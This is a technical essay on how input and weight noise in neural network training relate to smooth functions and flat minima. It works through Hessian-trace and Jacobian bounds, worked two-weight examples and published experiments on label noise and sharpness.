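Penalizing squared slopes also penalizes high frequencies. The wave A sin(ωx) has a mean squared slope of ½A²ω², so a wave with a tenth of the amplitude and ten times the frequency incurs the same penalty. In their Theorem 2, Camuto and colleagues extend this to general functions by writing the mean squared slope in terms of the function's Fourier transform, which describes how much of each frequency the function contains.

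That theorem averages over the data distribution, which limits what it implies for a finite training set. For example, with training inputs at −1, 0 and 1, the wave cos(2πnx) has zero slope at all three points for every whole number n, so a slope penalty at those points doesn't penalize the wave. The link to frequency is reliable only where the data are closely spaced relative to the wavelength.

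They trained six-layer networks to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Networks trained with noise in every layer except the last, or with the explicit penalty, learned functions with less high-frequency content than networks trained with neither. The target itself contained high frequencies, so suppressing them can remove signal as well as reduce overfitting.

Adding noise to every layer penalises the layers near the output most. By the chain rule, J₀ is the product of the derivatives of all the layers, J₁ is the product of all but the first, and so on. In a six-layer network, the last layer's derivative therefore appears in all six Jacobians, while the first layer's appears only in J₀. Camuto and colleagues predicted from this that each layer would learn a lower-frequency function than the one before. They tested ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative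 inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They found that the size of the active weights fell from layer to layer when the networks were trained with noise, but showed no such order without it.

Part of this pattern could arise without any change in the function, because a ReLU network can lower the hidden-layer penalties by scaling one layer up and the next one down, as in the two-weight example. The falling weights are therefore weaker evidence of smoothing than the measured frequencies. Input noise alone produces only the J₀ term, in which every layer appears once, so there is no reason to expect it to produce this pattern.

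Camuto and colleagues also compared noise in all layers with noise in the inputs alone, using two-layer networks. Noise in all layers made the entries of the input Jacobian smaller, and accuracy fell more slowly when they corrupted the test images. However, they added the hidden-layer noise on top of the input noise, so these networks received more noise in total. The smoothing effect measured with noise in every layer can therefore be larger than the effect of input noise alone.

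### Weight noise and the Hessian trace

With weight noise, each training step draws a random vector ε, computes the gradient at w + ε, and applies the update to the undisturbed weights w. Writing H_L for the loss Hessian, the averaged effect takes two lines to derive:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·∇L(w) + ½εᵀH_Lε

average over ε ≈ L(w) + ½σ² tr(H_L)

This trace is a measure of sharpness, so weight noise favours flat minima directly rather than by making the function smoother. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) adds the trace to the loss as an explicit penalty.

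Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, measured how much weight noise raised the loss of fine-tuned networks, averaged over 100 draws, and the approximation was within 3% of the measured increase. But when they fine-tuned an image classifier on three data sets, training with plain Gaussian weight noise raised test accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points over SGD.

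Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of single draws. The gradient at w + ε contains a random part H_Lε of order σ, which can mask the term that lowers the trace, because that term is only of order σ². Their method, noise stability optimisation, averages the gradients at w + ε and w − ε, which cancels the random part and keeps the trace-lowering term. Each step takes twice as much computation as a step of SGD, the same as SAM.

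On six image data sets, noise stability optimisation reached a lower Hessian trace than SGD, SAM and two variants of SAM. Its trace was on average 15.8% below the lowest of the others, and it reduced the largest eigenvalue by 9.7%. Zhang and colleagues report that it was up to 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the other sharpness-reducing methods, and 1.2 points more accurate on average. Caltech-256 was an exception, as plain SGD had both the highest trace and the highest accuracy, 80.0% against 78.1% for noise stability optimisation.

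Weight noise also penalizes the function differently from input noise. In the two-weight network with slope M = ab, the weight-noise penalty for a given slope is smallest when the two weights have equal size, where it is ⅔σ²|M|. The input-noise penalty is ½σ²M². On the three training points with σ = 1, input noise lowers the best slope from 1 to 0.4, and weight noise lowers it to exactly zero.

Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023) derived the general version for two-layer linear networks in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*. In these networks, weight noise penalises the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predictions on the training inputs. This favours low-rank predictions, which vary along only a few directions. Input noise gives the ridge penalty on the product of the weight matrices, and this penalty shrinks directions without removing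 them. Orvieto and colleagues also found that disturbing all the weights at once makes the variance explode as a network becomes very wide, so they disturb one randomly chosen layer per step.

### The part of the Hessian that Bishop could drop

For squared error with one output, the loss Hessian is the average over the training examples of

∇_w f ∇_w fᵀ + r∇²_w f,

where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. The average of the first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which contains only first derivatives of the network and in practice accounts for the Hessian's largest eigenvalues. The second part is the counterpart in weight space of Bishop's curvature term, and like that term it vanishes when the network interpolates. It is tempting to drop it for the same reason and treat weight noise as a penalty on the Gauss-Newton trace alone.

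Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, tested this step by training image classifiers with weight noise, a penalty on the full Hessian trace, or a penalty on the Gauss-Newton trace only. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the Gauss-Newton penalty raised accuracy by 1.6%, while the other two helped little. If the rest of the Hessian were negligible, all three should have performed about equally well.

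A related experiment also suggests that second derivatives matter during training. A penalty on the size of the loss gradient, a close relative of SAM, improved networks with GELU units but harmed networks with ReLU units. The two units have similar shapes, but the second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at its corner, while GELU is smooth. Dauphin and colleagues then changed the second derivative that the software used without changing the networks' outputs. ReLU networks given an artificial second derivative nearly matched GELU networks, and GELU networks with theirs removed did about as badly as ordinary ReLU networks. They suggest that second-derivative information helps training by indicating whether switching hidden units on or off would be useful, and that penalising this information directly, as weight noise does, makes it less available.

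These results concern accuracy, and Dauphin and colleagues did not measure whether the three methods led to equally flat minima. Orvieto and colleagues had already proved that the second part can be dropped in two cases. In the first, the second derivatives of each output with respect to the individual weights sum to zero. ReLU networks meet this condition away from their corners, because each output is linear in any single weight as long as no unit switches on or off. Normalisation layers, which standard image classifiers contain, break the condition. In the second case, the network can interpolate the training data under a strongly convex loss such as squared error. As the noise shrinks, minimising the averaged loss and minimising the loss with only the Gauss-Newton penalty then give nearly the same predictions.

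The theorems and the experiments are compatible. The theorems describe where the minimum lies for small noise, and the second theorem does not cover cross-entropy, which has no finite minimum when a classifier can separate its training data perfectly. Dauphin and colleagues trained with noise or penalties strong enough to change the result, and the residuals are nonzero for most of training. Bishop's argument for input noise is limited in the same way, but for weight noise there is now experimental evidence that the dropped term changes the outcome.

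### Weight noise and flatness since 2025

In *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian in three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. They used full-batch gradient descent, which has no mini-batch randomness. Without noise, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and hover there, because gradient descent becomes unstable in sharper regions. With weight noise, it settled at a lower value and test accuracy was higher.

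Their explanation relies on the residual effect. The random part H_Lε is largest in the sharpest directions, so training becomes unstable there sooner and moves to flatter regions. In their experiments, larger noise lowered the final sharpness, and so did averaging over fewer noise draws per step. The averaged penalty can't explain the second finding, because the number of draws doesn't change the averaged objective.

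This is hard to reconcile with the results of noise stability optimisation, which cancels H_Lε and ended with a Hessian trace 10.6% lower on average than plain weight noise did. That experiment found flatter minima with less of this randomness, while the other found them with more. The two experiments used different measures of sharpness, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on mini-batches, so both findings may hold in their own settings. Neither supports a general rule that leftover randomness leads to flatter minima.

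Flatness under weight noise also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) wanted networks that tolerate the imprecise weights stored in analogue hardware. They trained image classifiers on 100 classes and tested them with and without random noise in the weights. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter so that shrinking the weights would give no protection.

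| Training method | Test accuracy, exact weights | Test accuracy, disturbed weights (σ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 79.3% | 56.2% |
| Weight noise, σ = 0.05 | 78.7% | 70.4% |
| Weight noise, σ = 0.08 | 77.1% | 71.0% |
| SAM, radius 0.2 | 81.2% | 64.4% |
| SAM, radius 0.8 | 72.3% | 50.9% |

Weight noise made the networks much more tolerant of changes to their weights but slightly less accurate when the weights were exact. SAM with a small radius gave the best accuracy with exact weights but protected less against random disturbances than weight noise did. Jacobson and colleagues found that a large radius harms SAM because training enters flat regions with very small gradients and stalls before the loss is low. Ghosh and colleagues found an accuracy gain over gradient descent without mini-batches, while the comparison here is with SGD, which already has some randomness.

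Results on weight noise, such as its effect on the Hessian trace, do not carry over to input noise by analogy. The trace appears in the averaged objective for weight noise, but input noise can affect it only by changing which function the network learns and which weights training finds for that function. In the two-weight network, the trace is 1.3 when both weights are 1 and 10.7 when they are 4 and ¼, yet the input-noise penalty is the same. Showing that input noise leads to flatter minima would require connecting derivatives with respect to the input to derivatives with respect to the weights, and explaining why training with input noise should end at the first setting rather than the second.

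## Does a smoother function mean a flatter minimum?

The second step in the common explanation is the inference that a function with low input sensitivity has weights in a flat minimum. Ma and Ying's theorem goes in the other direction, showing that a flat minimum limits how steep the function can be at the training inputs. Their short proof also shows what would have to hold for low sensitivity to imply a flat minimum.

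### From a flat minimum to a smooth function

The first layer of a network multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁ before doing anything else with it. A change to the input and a change to W₁ can therefore have the same effect on all the later layers. For a network with one output, the argument has five steps:

1. Let h = W₁x be the result of the multiplication, and let s be the gradient of f with respect to h.
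2. The derivative of f with respect to the weight in row j and column k of W₁ is sⱼxₖ. The gradient with respect to the whole of W₁ therefore has length ‖s‖‖x‖.
3. The gradient with respect to the input is g = W₁ᵀs, so its length is at most ‖W₁‖‖s‖. Here ‖W₁‖ is the largest singular value of W₁, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector.
4. Eliminating s shows that ‖g‖ is at most ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ times the length of the gradient with respect to W₁.
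5. If the network interpolates and the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian trace tr(H_L) equals the mean squared length of the gradient with respect to all the weights. The first layer's share can't exceed this total.

Squaring the inequality in step 4 and averaging over the n training examples gives

(1/n) Σ‖g(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / minᵢ‖xᵢ‖²) · tr(H_L).

The left side is the quantity in Bishop's penalty. It must be small at a flat minimum if the first layer is not too large and no training input is too small.

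The claim about input noise depends on the converse, that a smoother function means a flatter minimum, and the inequality doesn't imply this. A network could have a tiny input gradient and a very sharp minimum and still satisfy the inequality.

The bound may reveal little about sharpness, as the straight line from the three-point example shows. One of the inputs is zero, which makes the right side infinite, but including the derivative with respect to the line's offset replaces ‖x‖² with ‖x‖² + 1. The inequality then becomes u² ≤ (5/3)u², where u is the slope and 5/3 is the Hessian trace. If new labels raise the slope from 1 to 5, both sides grow 25-fold, but the right side grows only because the first-layer norm increases, while the Hessian trace stays at 5/3.

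Ma and Ying also extend the bound from the training inputs to points near them. Moving the input from x to x + δ has the same effect on the later layers as keeping x and adding V = W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁, because Vx = W₁δ. The size of V is at most ‖W₁‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, so a small enough move in the input corresponds to a small change in the weights. If the gradient with respect to the weights stays moderate throughout a small region around the trained weights, the input gradient stays moderate throughout a small region around x.

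Step 2 requires every entry of W₁ to be a separate weight. Ma and Ying list convolutional networks among the models their argument covers, but a convolutional layer reuses the same few weights at every position in an image. The derivative for a shared weight is a sum over positions, and its terms can cancel. For example, the inequality fails for f(x) = b₁wx₁ + b₂wx₂, with a shared weight w = 1 and output weights b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, trained on the single input (1, 1) with label 0. The squared input gradient and the Hessian trace are both 2, but the right side of the formula is only 1. The theorem holds for networks with a fully connected first layer, but for convolutional networks the evidence has to come from experiments.

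### What the converse would need

To reverse the argument, one would have to turn every change in the weights into a change in the input. A change V to the first layer alters h by Vx, so an input change δ reproduces it if W₁δ = Vx. This equation has a solution for every V only if W₁ can produce every possible h, which requires at least as many inputs as first-layer units. Let τ be the smallest singular value of W₁ in that case. Then ‖g‖ ≥ τ‖s‖, and

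first-layer share of tr(H_L) ≤ (maxᵢ‖xᵢ‖² / τ²) · (1/n) Σ‖g(xᵢ)‖².

This is a converse, but a weak one. The fully connected network in Ma and Ying's experiments has 784 inputs and 500 units in its first layer, so it meets the condition on width. The largest singular value of that layer is about 1.03 at the start of training. A random matrix with that shape and largest singular value has a smallest singular value τ of about 0.12, so 1/τ² is about 75. Training with input noise does not prevent τ from falling further.

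When the first layer is wider than the input, τ is effectively zero and the bound disappears, because the contributions of different units can be large yet cancel in the function. For example, a network with one input, two hidden units and no nonlinearity can have incoming weights that are both 1 and outgoing weights of ½ + t and ½ − t. It computes f(x) = x for every t, so its smoothness doesn't change, but its Hessian trace on the three training points is 1.67 when t = 0 and 135 when t = 10.

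A separate difficulty is that the converse bounds only the first layer's share of the trace. In the two-weight network with a = 4 and b = ¼, the second layer contributes 10.67 of the total trace of 10.71. In general, if the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden activations, the output weights contribute the mean squared length of those activations. This can be large even if the function is constant, because the weighted activations can cancel. A penalty on the input gradient does not directly limit this quantity.

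### Noise in linear models

In linear regression, input noise makes the function smoother by shrinking its slope. It doesn't make the minimum flatter, because the Hessian of the clean loss doesn't depend on the slope.

The other measures of sharpness make noise look worse. The weights that minimise the noisy loss don't minimise the clean loss, so a small move from them can raise the clean loss more than the same move from the clean minimum would. For the three-point data with σ = 0.5, the greatest rise in the clean loss within a radius of 0.1 is 0.005 at the clean minimum and about 0.022 at the weights trained with noise. Noise also adds σ² to the loss's second derivative with respect to the slope, so the trace of the Hessian is 1.92 for the noisy loss, compared with 1.67 for the clean loss. A claim that noise flattens the minimum therefore needs to specify both the loss and the measure of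 sharpness.

For a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, noise can raise the sharpness of the clean loss. Suppose the classifier's score is ux, and the data are one example with label 1 at x = 1 and one with label 0 at x = −1. Without noise, training keeps increasing u, so the probability p of the correct class approaches 1 and the second derivative of the loss, p(1 − p), approaches zero. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, the averaged loss has its minimum at u = 2, where the second derivative of the clean loss is 0.105. The loss stays curved because noise stops the score from becoming steep.

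### Many weight settings for one function

A more general problem applies to deep networks, where the Hessian does depend on the weights, unlike in these linear examples. Like Bishop's penalty, the exact averaged loss depends on the weights only through the function the network computes, for every noise level and every choice of ℓ. So if a flat and a sharp weight setting give the same function, the averaged effect of the noise doesn't favor the flat one.

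In any ReLU network, rescaling neighbouring layers can give weights that compute the same function but sit at minima of different flatness. A smoother function may therefore allow a flatter minimum, but it doesn't guarantee one. In the two-weight network, the flattest minimum for a line of slope M has a Hessian trace of 4|M|/3. A gentler line can therefore have a lower trace, but its trace can also be arbitrarily large, depending on the weights.

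Ma and Ying recognise that rescaling could also make their own bound useless, by inflating ‖W₁‖ without changing the function, but argue that SGD doesn't reach such unbalanced settings in practice. When the learning rate is very small, training approximately preserves a quantity that compares the weights of neighbouring layers, so one layer can't grow on its own. In their fully connected network, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 steps and 2.27 after 50,000, by which time it had almost stopped growing. The factor ‖W₁‖² in the bound therefore grew nearly fivefold.

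This reply relies on the path of training, which the smoothness of the final function doesn't determine. It also doesn't account for units that cancel each other. In the network with two hidden units, the first unit can have incoming and outgoing weights of √(t + ½), and the second an incoming weight of √(t − ½) and an outgoing weight of −√(t − ½). Both units are balanced and the function is still f(x) = x, but the Hessian trace is 8t/3, which grows without limit as t increases.

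### The Jacobian that is missing from the Hessian

MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, look for a connection between sharpness and sensitivity to the input that holds throughout training and for cross-entropy as well as squared error. They measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian and sensitivity by the largest singular value of the input Jacobian. They start from the experimental finding that the Gauss-Newton matrix accounts for the Hessian's largest eigenvalues.

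The Gauss-Newton matrix has the form AᵀA, where A contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, scaled according to the curvature of the loss. The matrix AAᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues and is easier to interpret, because it separates into one term for each of the L layers:

AAᵀ = C (Σ JₗDₗDₗᵀJₗᵀ) Cᵀ, with l running from 1 to L.

Here C is the square root of the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. Dₗ is the derivative of layer l's activations with respect to that layer's weights, and Jₗ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to those activations.

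The sum starts at J₁, so it doesn't include the input Jacobian, J₀, which is the only Jacobian that input noise penalises. J₀ is J₁ multiplied by the first layer's derivative with respect to its input. Training can therefore reduce J₀ by reducing J₁, which would tend to lower the sharpness, or by changing only the first layer, which might not.

MacDonald and colleagues use this formula to conjecture that, under certain conditions, a larger input Jacobian causes greater sharpness, and lower sharpness causes a smaller input Jacobian. They call this an ansatz and say it lacks a rigorous proof. The conjecture does not include the claim that a smaller input Jacobian causes lower sharpness. They also write that the Hessian "can be large even without the Jacobian being large", and in that case a smoother function would not mean a flatter minimum.

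An experiment by MacDonald and colleagues supports the conjecture. A network that fits different labels at nearby inputs must be steep somewhere between them. They reduced the steepness that training requires by using label smoothing, which moves the target probabilities closer together. They trained two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, and with more label smoothing, both the Jacobian and the sharpness grew less during training. In a linear regression, moving the labels closer together would have changed the slope but not the sharpness, so the deep networks have a connection between the two that the linear model lacks.

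They name three factors that can break this connection, and they tested each.

The scaling matrix C is one of them, and it shrinks towards zero when a classifier trained with cross-entropy becomes very confident. In a run of 90 passes through the data without label smoothing, the outputs kept growing and the sharpness eventually collapsed, whereas with smoothing it levelled off above zero. The networks trained without smoothing, whose targets are more widely separated, therefore ended in the flatter region, reversing the ordering from early in training. In a related experiment that varied weight decay, SGD without weight decay reached almost zero sharpness but a relatively large Jacobian, so with cross-entropy even a flat minimum may not mean a smooth function.

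Another factor is the weight derivative Dₗ, which depends on the size of the activations entering the layer. MacDonald and colleagues multiplied all the inputs of small fully connected networks by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Smaller multipliers brought the inputs closer together, so the function had to change over shorter distances and its Jacobian grew more, but the sharpness grew less. Similarly, halving the inputs of the straight line doubles the slope it needs to fit the labels and quarters the second derivative of the loss with respect to that slope.

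The last factor is the missing first-layer Jacobian. To study it, they repeated an earlier experiment in which small networks fit eight points. Networks that started from a rapidly varying function ended with a rough curve through the points, while those that started from a slowly varying function ended with a smooth curve. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs for networks with ReLU units and networks whose units apply a Gaussian bump.

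| Units and fit | Input Jacobian | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | First-layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, rough | 122 ± 81 | 14,211 ± 4,767 | 9.61 |
| ReLU, smooth | 43 ± 8 | 9,922 ± 3,330 | 9.56 |
| Gaussian, rough | 327 ± 183 | 13,518 ± 3,872 | 9.09 |
| Gaussian, smooth | 84 ± 49 | 18,354 ± 5,752 | 0.56 |

The smooth ReLU networks were flatter than the rough ones, but the smooth Gaussian networks were sharper than their rough counterparts. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that the first layer explains the difference. It is tiny in the smooth Gaussian networks, so the later layers have to be steeper to fit the points, and only the later layers' Jacobians count towards the sharpness. The algebra behind this explanation is exact, but they warn that the large variation makes the trend uncertain. With ten runs each, both differences in sharpness are a little over twice their standard error,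 so the evidence for them is suggestive.

### Yoo and Yoon's argument for the converse

Yoo and Yoon present the strongest case for inferring flat weights from low loss around the inputs. They avoid the problem of a wide first layer by comparing the effects of input and weight changes on the output. Let J_w be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to all the weights. To first order, moving the weights by Δ has the same effect on the output as moving the input by δ if

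J₀δ = J_wΔ.

A classifier usually has far fewer outputs than inputs. If J₀ also has full rank, meaning that small input changes can move the output in any direction, the equation always has a solution. The shortest solution has length at most ‖Δ‖ times the largest singular value of J_w divided by the smallest singular value of J₀.

Now suppose that the loss is low at every point within a distance γ of every training input. Any weight change that matches an input change of that length or less must also leave the loss low. The weights therefore lie in a flat region whose radius is at least

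γ × (smallest singular value of J₀) / (largest singular value of J_w),

taking the lowest value over the training set. This covers the weights of every layer, and it goes in the direction that the second link needs.

Input noise is supposed to make the entries of J₀ small. This lowers its singular values, which appear in the numerator, and so shrinks the guaranteed radius unless γ grows or J_w shrinks to compensate. The argument establishes that the loss is low for all the outputs that nearby inputs can produce, and concludes that weight changes leading to those same outputs also keep the loss low. A less sensitive function produces a narrower range of outputs from the same neighbourhood, so the argument covers fewer weight changes.

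On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon measured a smallest singular value of 0.20 for the inputs and a largest of 52.56 for the weights. They consider these values moderate enough to keep the bounds from being loose. But the ratio is 0.0038, so low loss within a distance of 1 from each image guarantees low loss only within about 0.004 of the weights.

Their Theorem 2 applies this result to augmentation. In the theorem, a minimum is b-flat if the loss stays exactly the same for every weight change of length up to b. According to the theorem, the smallest b among all weight settings with zero loss on the augmented data is at least as large as the smallest b among all those with zero loss on the original data.

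If flatness means the same thing for both groups, this follows without any link between inputs and weights. The augmentations in the theorem cover every point close to each original example, so a continuous function with zero loss on all of them also has zero loss on the example itself. Every augmented solution is therefore also an original solution, and the least flat member of a subset is at least as flat as the least flat member of the whole set. The theorem does not compare the solutions that training typically finds with and without augmentation.

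The proof is meant to establish a stronger result. It relies on an original solution with b = 0, whose loss is zero at the training examples and positive everywhere else, and on the claim that every augmented solution has b at least equal to the positive radius above. This claim fails for squared error. Zero loss throughout a neighbourhood means that the function equals the label there, so J₀ is zero at the training input and the guaranteed radius is zero. If the network has an output offset, any change to it moves every prediction away from its label, so b = 0 for every solution in both groups and the theorem reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

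Yoo and Yoon justify the full-rank assumption with Sard's theorem. Under this theorem, the inputs where a smooth function loses rank map to a set of outputs with measure zero, but the set of those inputs can be large. For example, a constant function loses rank at every input but has only one output value.

The argument makes more sense for a loss that ignores small changes in the output, such as the share of misclassified examples. A classifier can then have zero loss around an input while its scores vary there, so the radius can remain positive. But the derivation relies on a first-order expansion, and the guarantee still weakens as the scores become less sensitive to the input.

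### Correlations across trained networks

Even without a theorem, smoothness and flatness could go together in trained networks. Ma and Ying tested this with three kinds of network on subsets of standard image collections: a fully connected network on 5,000 images of clothing, a small convolutional network on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, and a residual network (one with connections that skip layers) on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100. They trained five networks for each learning rate and batch size, then compared the root mean square of the input gradient with that of the weight gradient. The square of the second quantity is the Hessian trace at interpolation.

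The two quantities were strongly correlated in all three kinds of network. Larger learning rates and smaller batches lowered both, which fits Ma and Ying's theory that SGD is unstable at sharp minima. However, the experiments changed settings that are thought to affect flatness and then observed smoothness, so the correlation could come entirely from the effect of flatness on smoothness, which Ma and Ying had already proved. They did not make the function smoother by other means and check whether the minimum became flatter.

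Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) point out in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* that the inequality alone can't explain such a strong correlation either. The factor ‖W₁‖²/min‖xᵢ‖² varies so much between networks that the right side of the inequality can rise when the trace falls. Chen and colleagues extend the inequality to networks with several outputs and improve it in two ways.

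Their first change replaces the smallest input norm with an average. They measure smoothness by maximum local sensitivity, the mean over the training inputs of the largest singular value of the input Jacobian, and show that it is at most

‖W₁‖ · √((1/n) Σ 1/‖xᵢ‖²) · √tr(H_L).

This makes the bound less dependent on a single unusual input. If 99 inputs have length 1 and one has length 0.1, the old bound contains a factor of 10 for the smallest input, while the averaged factor is about 1.4.

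They also apply the argument to every layer and add up the output's sensitivities to each layer's input. Their bound uses the weight gradients of all the layers, whereas Ma and Ying's starts with the first layer's gradient and then replaces it with the larger total. However, the sum includes sensitivity to hidden activations, as does the penalty from adding noise to every layer. Input noise directly penalises only the first term of the sum.

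Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks for each combination of architecture and data set, varying the learning rate, batch size and starting weights. Maximum local sensitivity correlated positively with sharpness, which they measured by the Hessian trace. But in some cases this sensitivity correlated negatively with its own upper bound, which they attribute to the factor in the bound containing the first-layer weights. Network-wide sensitivity correlated positively with its bound in every case.

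Chen and colleagues also tracked networks during training on CIFAR-10. Once the training loss was very low, sharpness and sensitivity fell together. With a batch size of 32, sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 steps, but the network kept shrinking small volumes around its inputs by an increasing factor. They infer that something besides sharpness drives this kind of smoothing.

Chen and colleagues' broadest test used 181 pretrained vision transformers, image models built on the same architecture as language models. These models had been trained with cross-entropy, so the researchers passed the outputs through a sigmoid and calculated sharpness from squared error instead. They normalised the sensitivity by the size of the input and used adaptive sharpness, which disturbs each weight in proportion to its size. Models with lower adaptive sharpness generally had lower normalised sensitivity,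 although some models from two families, MobileViT and FastViT, formed clusters well away from the trend. There was no correlation without the normalisation.

One would expect the correlation to be missing if ordinary sharpness depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Networks with the same architecture and similar initial weights have similar scales, so ordinary sharpness can still be informative within that group. Adaptive sharpness removes the effect of scale, but a smoother function still doesn't guarantee a flatter minimum. In the example of two hidden units whose contributions cancel, the adaptive version of the trace also grows without limit as t increases, though the function stays the same. Chen and colleagues' theorems for measures of this kind again bound sensitivity by sharpness, not the other way round.

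A better test of the second link would make functions smoother by changing the training data, then measure sharpness. MacDonald and colleagues came close to this. They compared four training methods on image classifiers: label smoothing, augmentation with random crops and flips, mixup (which blends pairs of training examples and their labels), and SAM. They measured smoothness and sharpness on clean images. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, all four methods reduced the input Jacobian, at least at low strength, but only SAM, the one method that acts directly on the weights, reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

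## What the leftover randomness does to training

Flat and sharp weights that compute the same function have the same averaged loss, so any tendency of input noise to lead training to the flat ones must come from the residual effect. The gradient for a single noise draw differs from the averaged gradient by a random amount. These differences average to zero, but they can still move the weights in a consistent direction because the effect of a random push on the loss depends on where the weights are.

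### A noisy input acts like a wrong label

Suppose a network f with one output fits a training example exactly, so f(x) = y. Adding small noise ξ to the input changes the output to about y + g·ξ, where g is the gradient of f with respect to the input, so the error is about g·ξ. The clean input would produce the same error if its label were y − g·ξ. When a network nearly fits its training data exactly, input noise therefore resembles label noise with variance σ²‖g‖².

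The gradient with respect to the weights shows how far the resemblance goes. At interpolation it is

∇ℓ(f(x + ξ; w), y) = (g·ξ)∇f + terms of order σ².

The part written out is exactly what a wrong label would produce, and it averages to zero. The terms of order σ² average to the push from Bishop's slope and curvature terms, a push that label noise lacks. So input noise is label noise plus an averaged penalty, and the label noise is stronger at training points where the function is steep.

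### Why label noise lowers the Hessian trace

Theorists understand label noise much better than input noise. Take a network that interpolates, with loss equal to half the squared error, and add a fresh random error of variance s² to the label at each step. In a large network the weights with zero loss form a connected surface, which one can picture as the floor of a valley. If the learning rate is small, label noise moves the weights along this floor in three stages:

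1. A wrong label pushes the weights along ∇f for the example in use. Moving in that direction changes the network's prediction, so the push always goes up the valley's sides and never along its floor.
2. The slope of the loss pulls the weights back. In steeply curved directions the pushes are stronger, but so is the pull, and the two balance. The weights end up hovering above the floor with the same variance, ½ηs², in every curved direction.
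3. Hovering raises the average loss by ¼ηs² tr(H_L). This extra loss is smaller where the valley is wider, so on average the weights slide along the floor towards a lower Hessian trace.

Each step moves the weights by about ¼η²s² times the component of the trace's gradient that runs along the floor. This drift is slow because η is squared.

In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), Damian, Ma and Lee proved a version that doesn't require a vanishing learning rate. They showed that SGD with label noise converges to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharp minima. The strength of the penalty depends on the learning rate, the label noise and the batch size. At large learning rates, the penalty falls more heavily on large eigenvalues of the Hessian than on small ones.

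The drift also shows up in experiments. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports training a product of several matrices to match linear measurements of a target matrix, with label noise of variance 1 and batches of 50. The Hessian trace and the sum of the product's singular values both fell during training, and the solution with the smallest sum generalised better.

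### Two weights and one example

The earlier two-weight network, f(x) = abx, is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of input noise exactly when it trains on the single example x = 1, y = 1. With loss ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian trace is a² + b², so the flattest weights that fit the example are a = b = 1, with a trace of 2.

With noise ξ on the input, the loss is ½(ab(1 + ξ) − 1)². Its derivative with respect to a is cb and its derivative with respect to b is ca, where

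c = (ab(1 + ξ) − 1)(1 + ξ).

One step replaces a with a − ηcb and b with b − ηca. When these are squared and subtracted, the cross terms cancel and leave

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²c²) × old (a² − b²).

Unless c is very large, each step shrinks the imbalance a² − b², whatever the sign of the noise. With ab fixed, a smaller imbalance means a lower trace, so the residual effect moves this network toward flatter minima.

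How fast the imbalance shrinks depends on the average of c². The averaged loss is lowest at ab = 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.917 for σ = 0.3. At that point, c has mean zero and variance 0.0764. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the imbalance by 0.99924 on average, so it halves in about 908 steps. In actual training, ab fluctuates around 0.917, which raises the average of c², so the imbalance halves in roughly 600 to 800 steps. Starting from a = 2 and b = ½, the first halving lowers the trace from 4.25 to about 2.6.

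This drift comes entirely from the randomness. If every step averaged the gradient over M independent draws, the variance of c would be M times smaller and the drift about M times slower. The table assumes that ab stays at 0.917.

| Noise draws per step | Steps until the imbalance halves |
|---|---|
| One | about 900 |
| One draw and its negative | about 5,100 |
| Ten independent draws | about 9,100 |
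| The exact average | never |

Pairing a draw with its negative is so effective because it cancels the part of c that is linear in ξ, which acts like a wrong label. In the last row, c is zero once ab reaches its best value, and training stops wherever it is along the valley. Gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the averaged loss keeps the imbalance at its initial value.

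Randomness also makes very sharp weights unstable. At a = 4 and b = ¼ the trace is about 16. Ordinary gradient descent with η = 0.1 is stable there, because η times the trace is about 1.6, which is below 2. But with input noise of σ = 0.3, the mean square of a small deviation of ab from its best value grows by about 50% per step. Larger deviations make c larger, which shrinks the imbalance faster, provided training doesn't diverge first.

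The network's function is nearly the same line at the end of the drift as at the start, so any improvement on new data would need another cause.

### Fast and slow drift

The two-weight network is a special case, because every function that fits its one example has the same slope there. A large network can fit its data exactly with many functions, some steeper than others, so the averaged penalty also pushes the weights along the valley floor.

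Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, calculated how quickly different kinds of noise move the weights once the loss is near zero. In the limit of small learning rate η and small noise level σ, an averaged penalty that differs among zero-loss weights takes effect after about 1/(ησ²) steps. Label noise has no such penalty because it only adds a constant to the averaged loss, and its drift takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, these times are about 110 and 1,100 steps, before constant factors that depend on the network.

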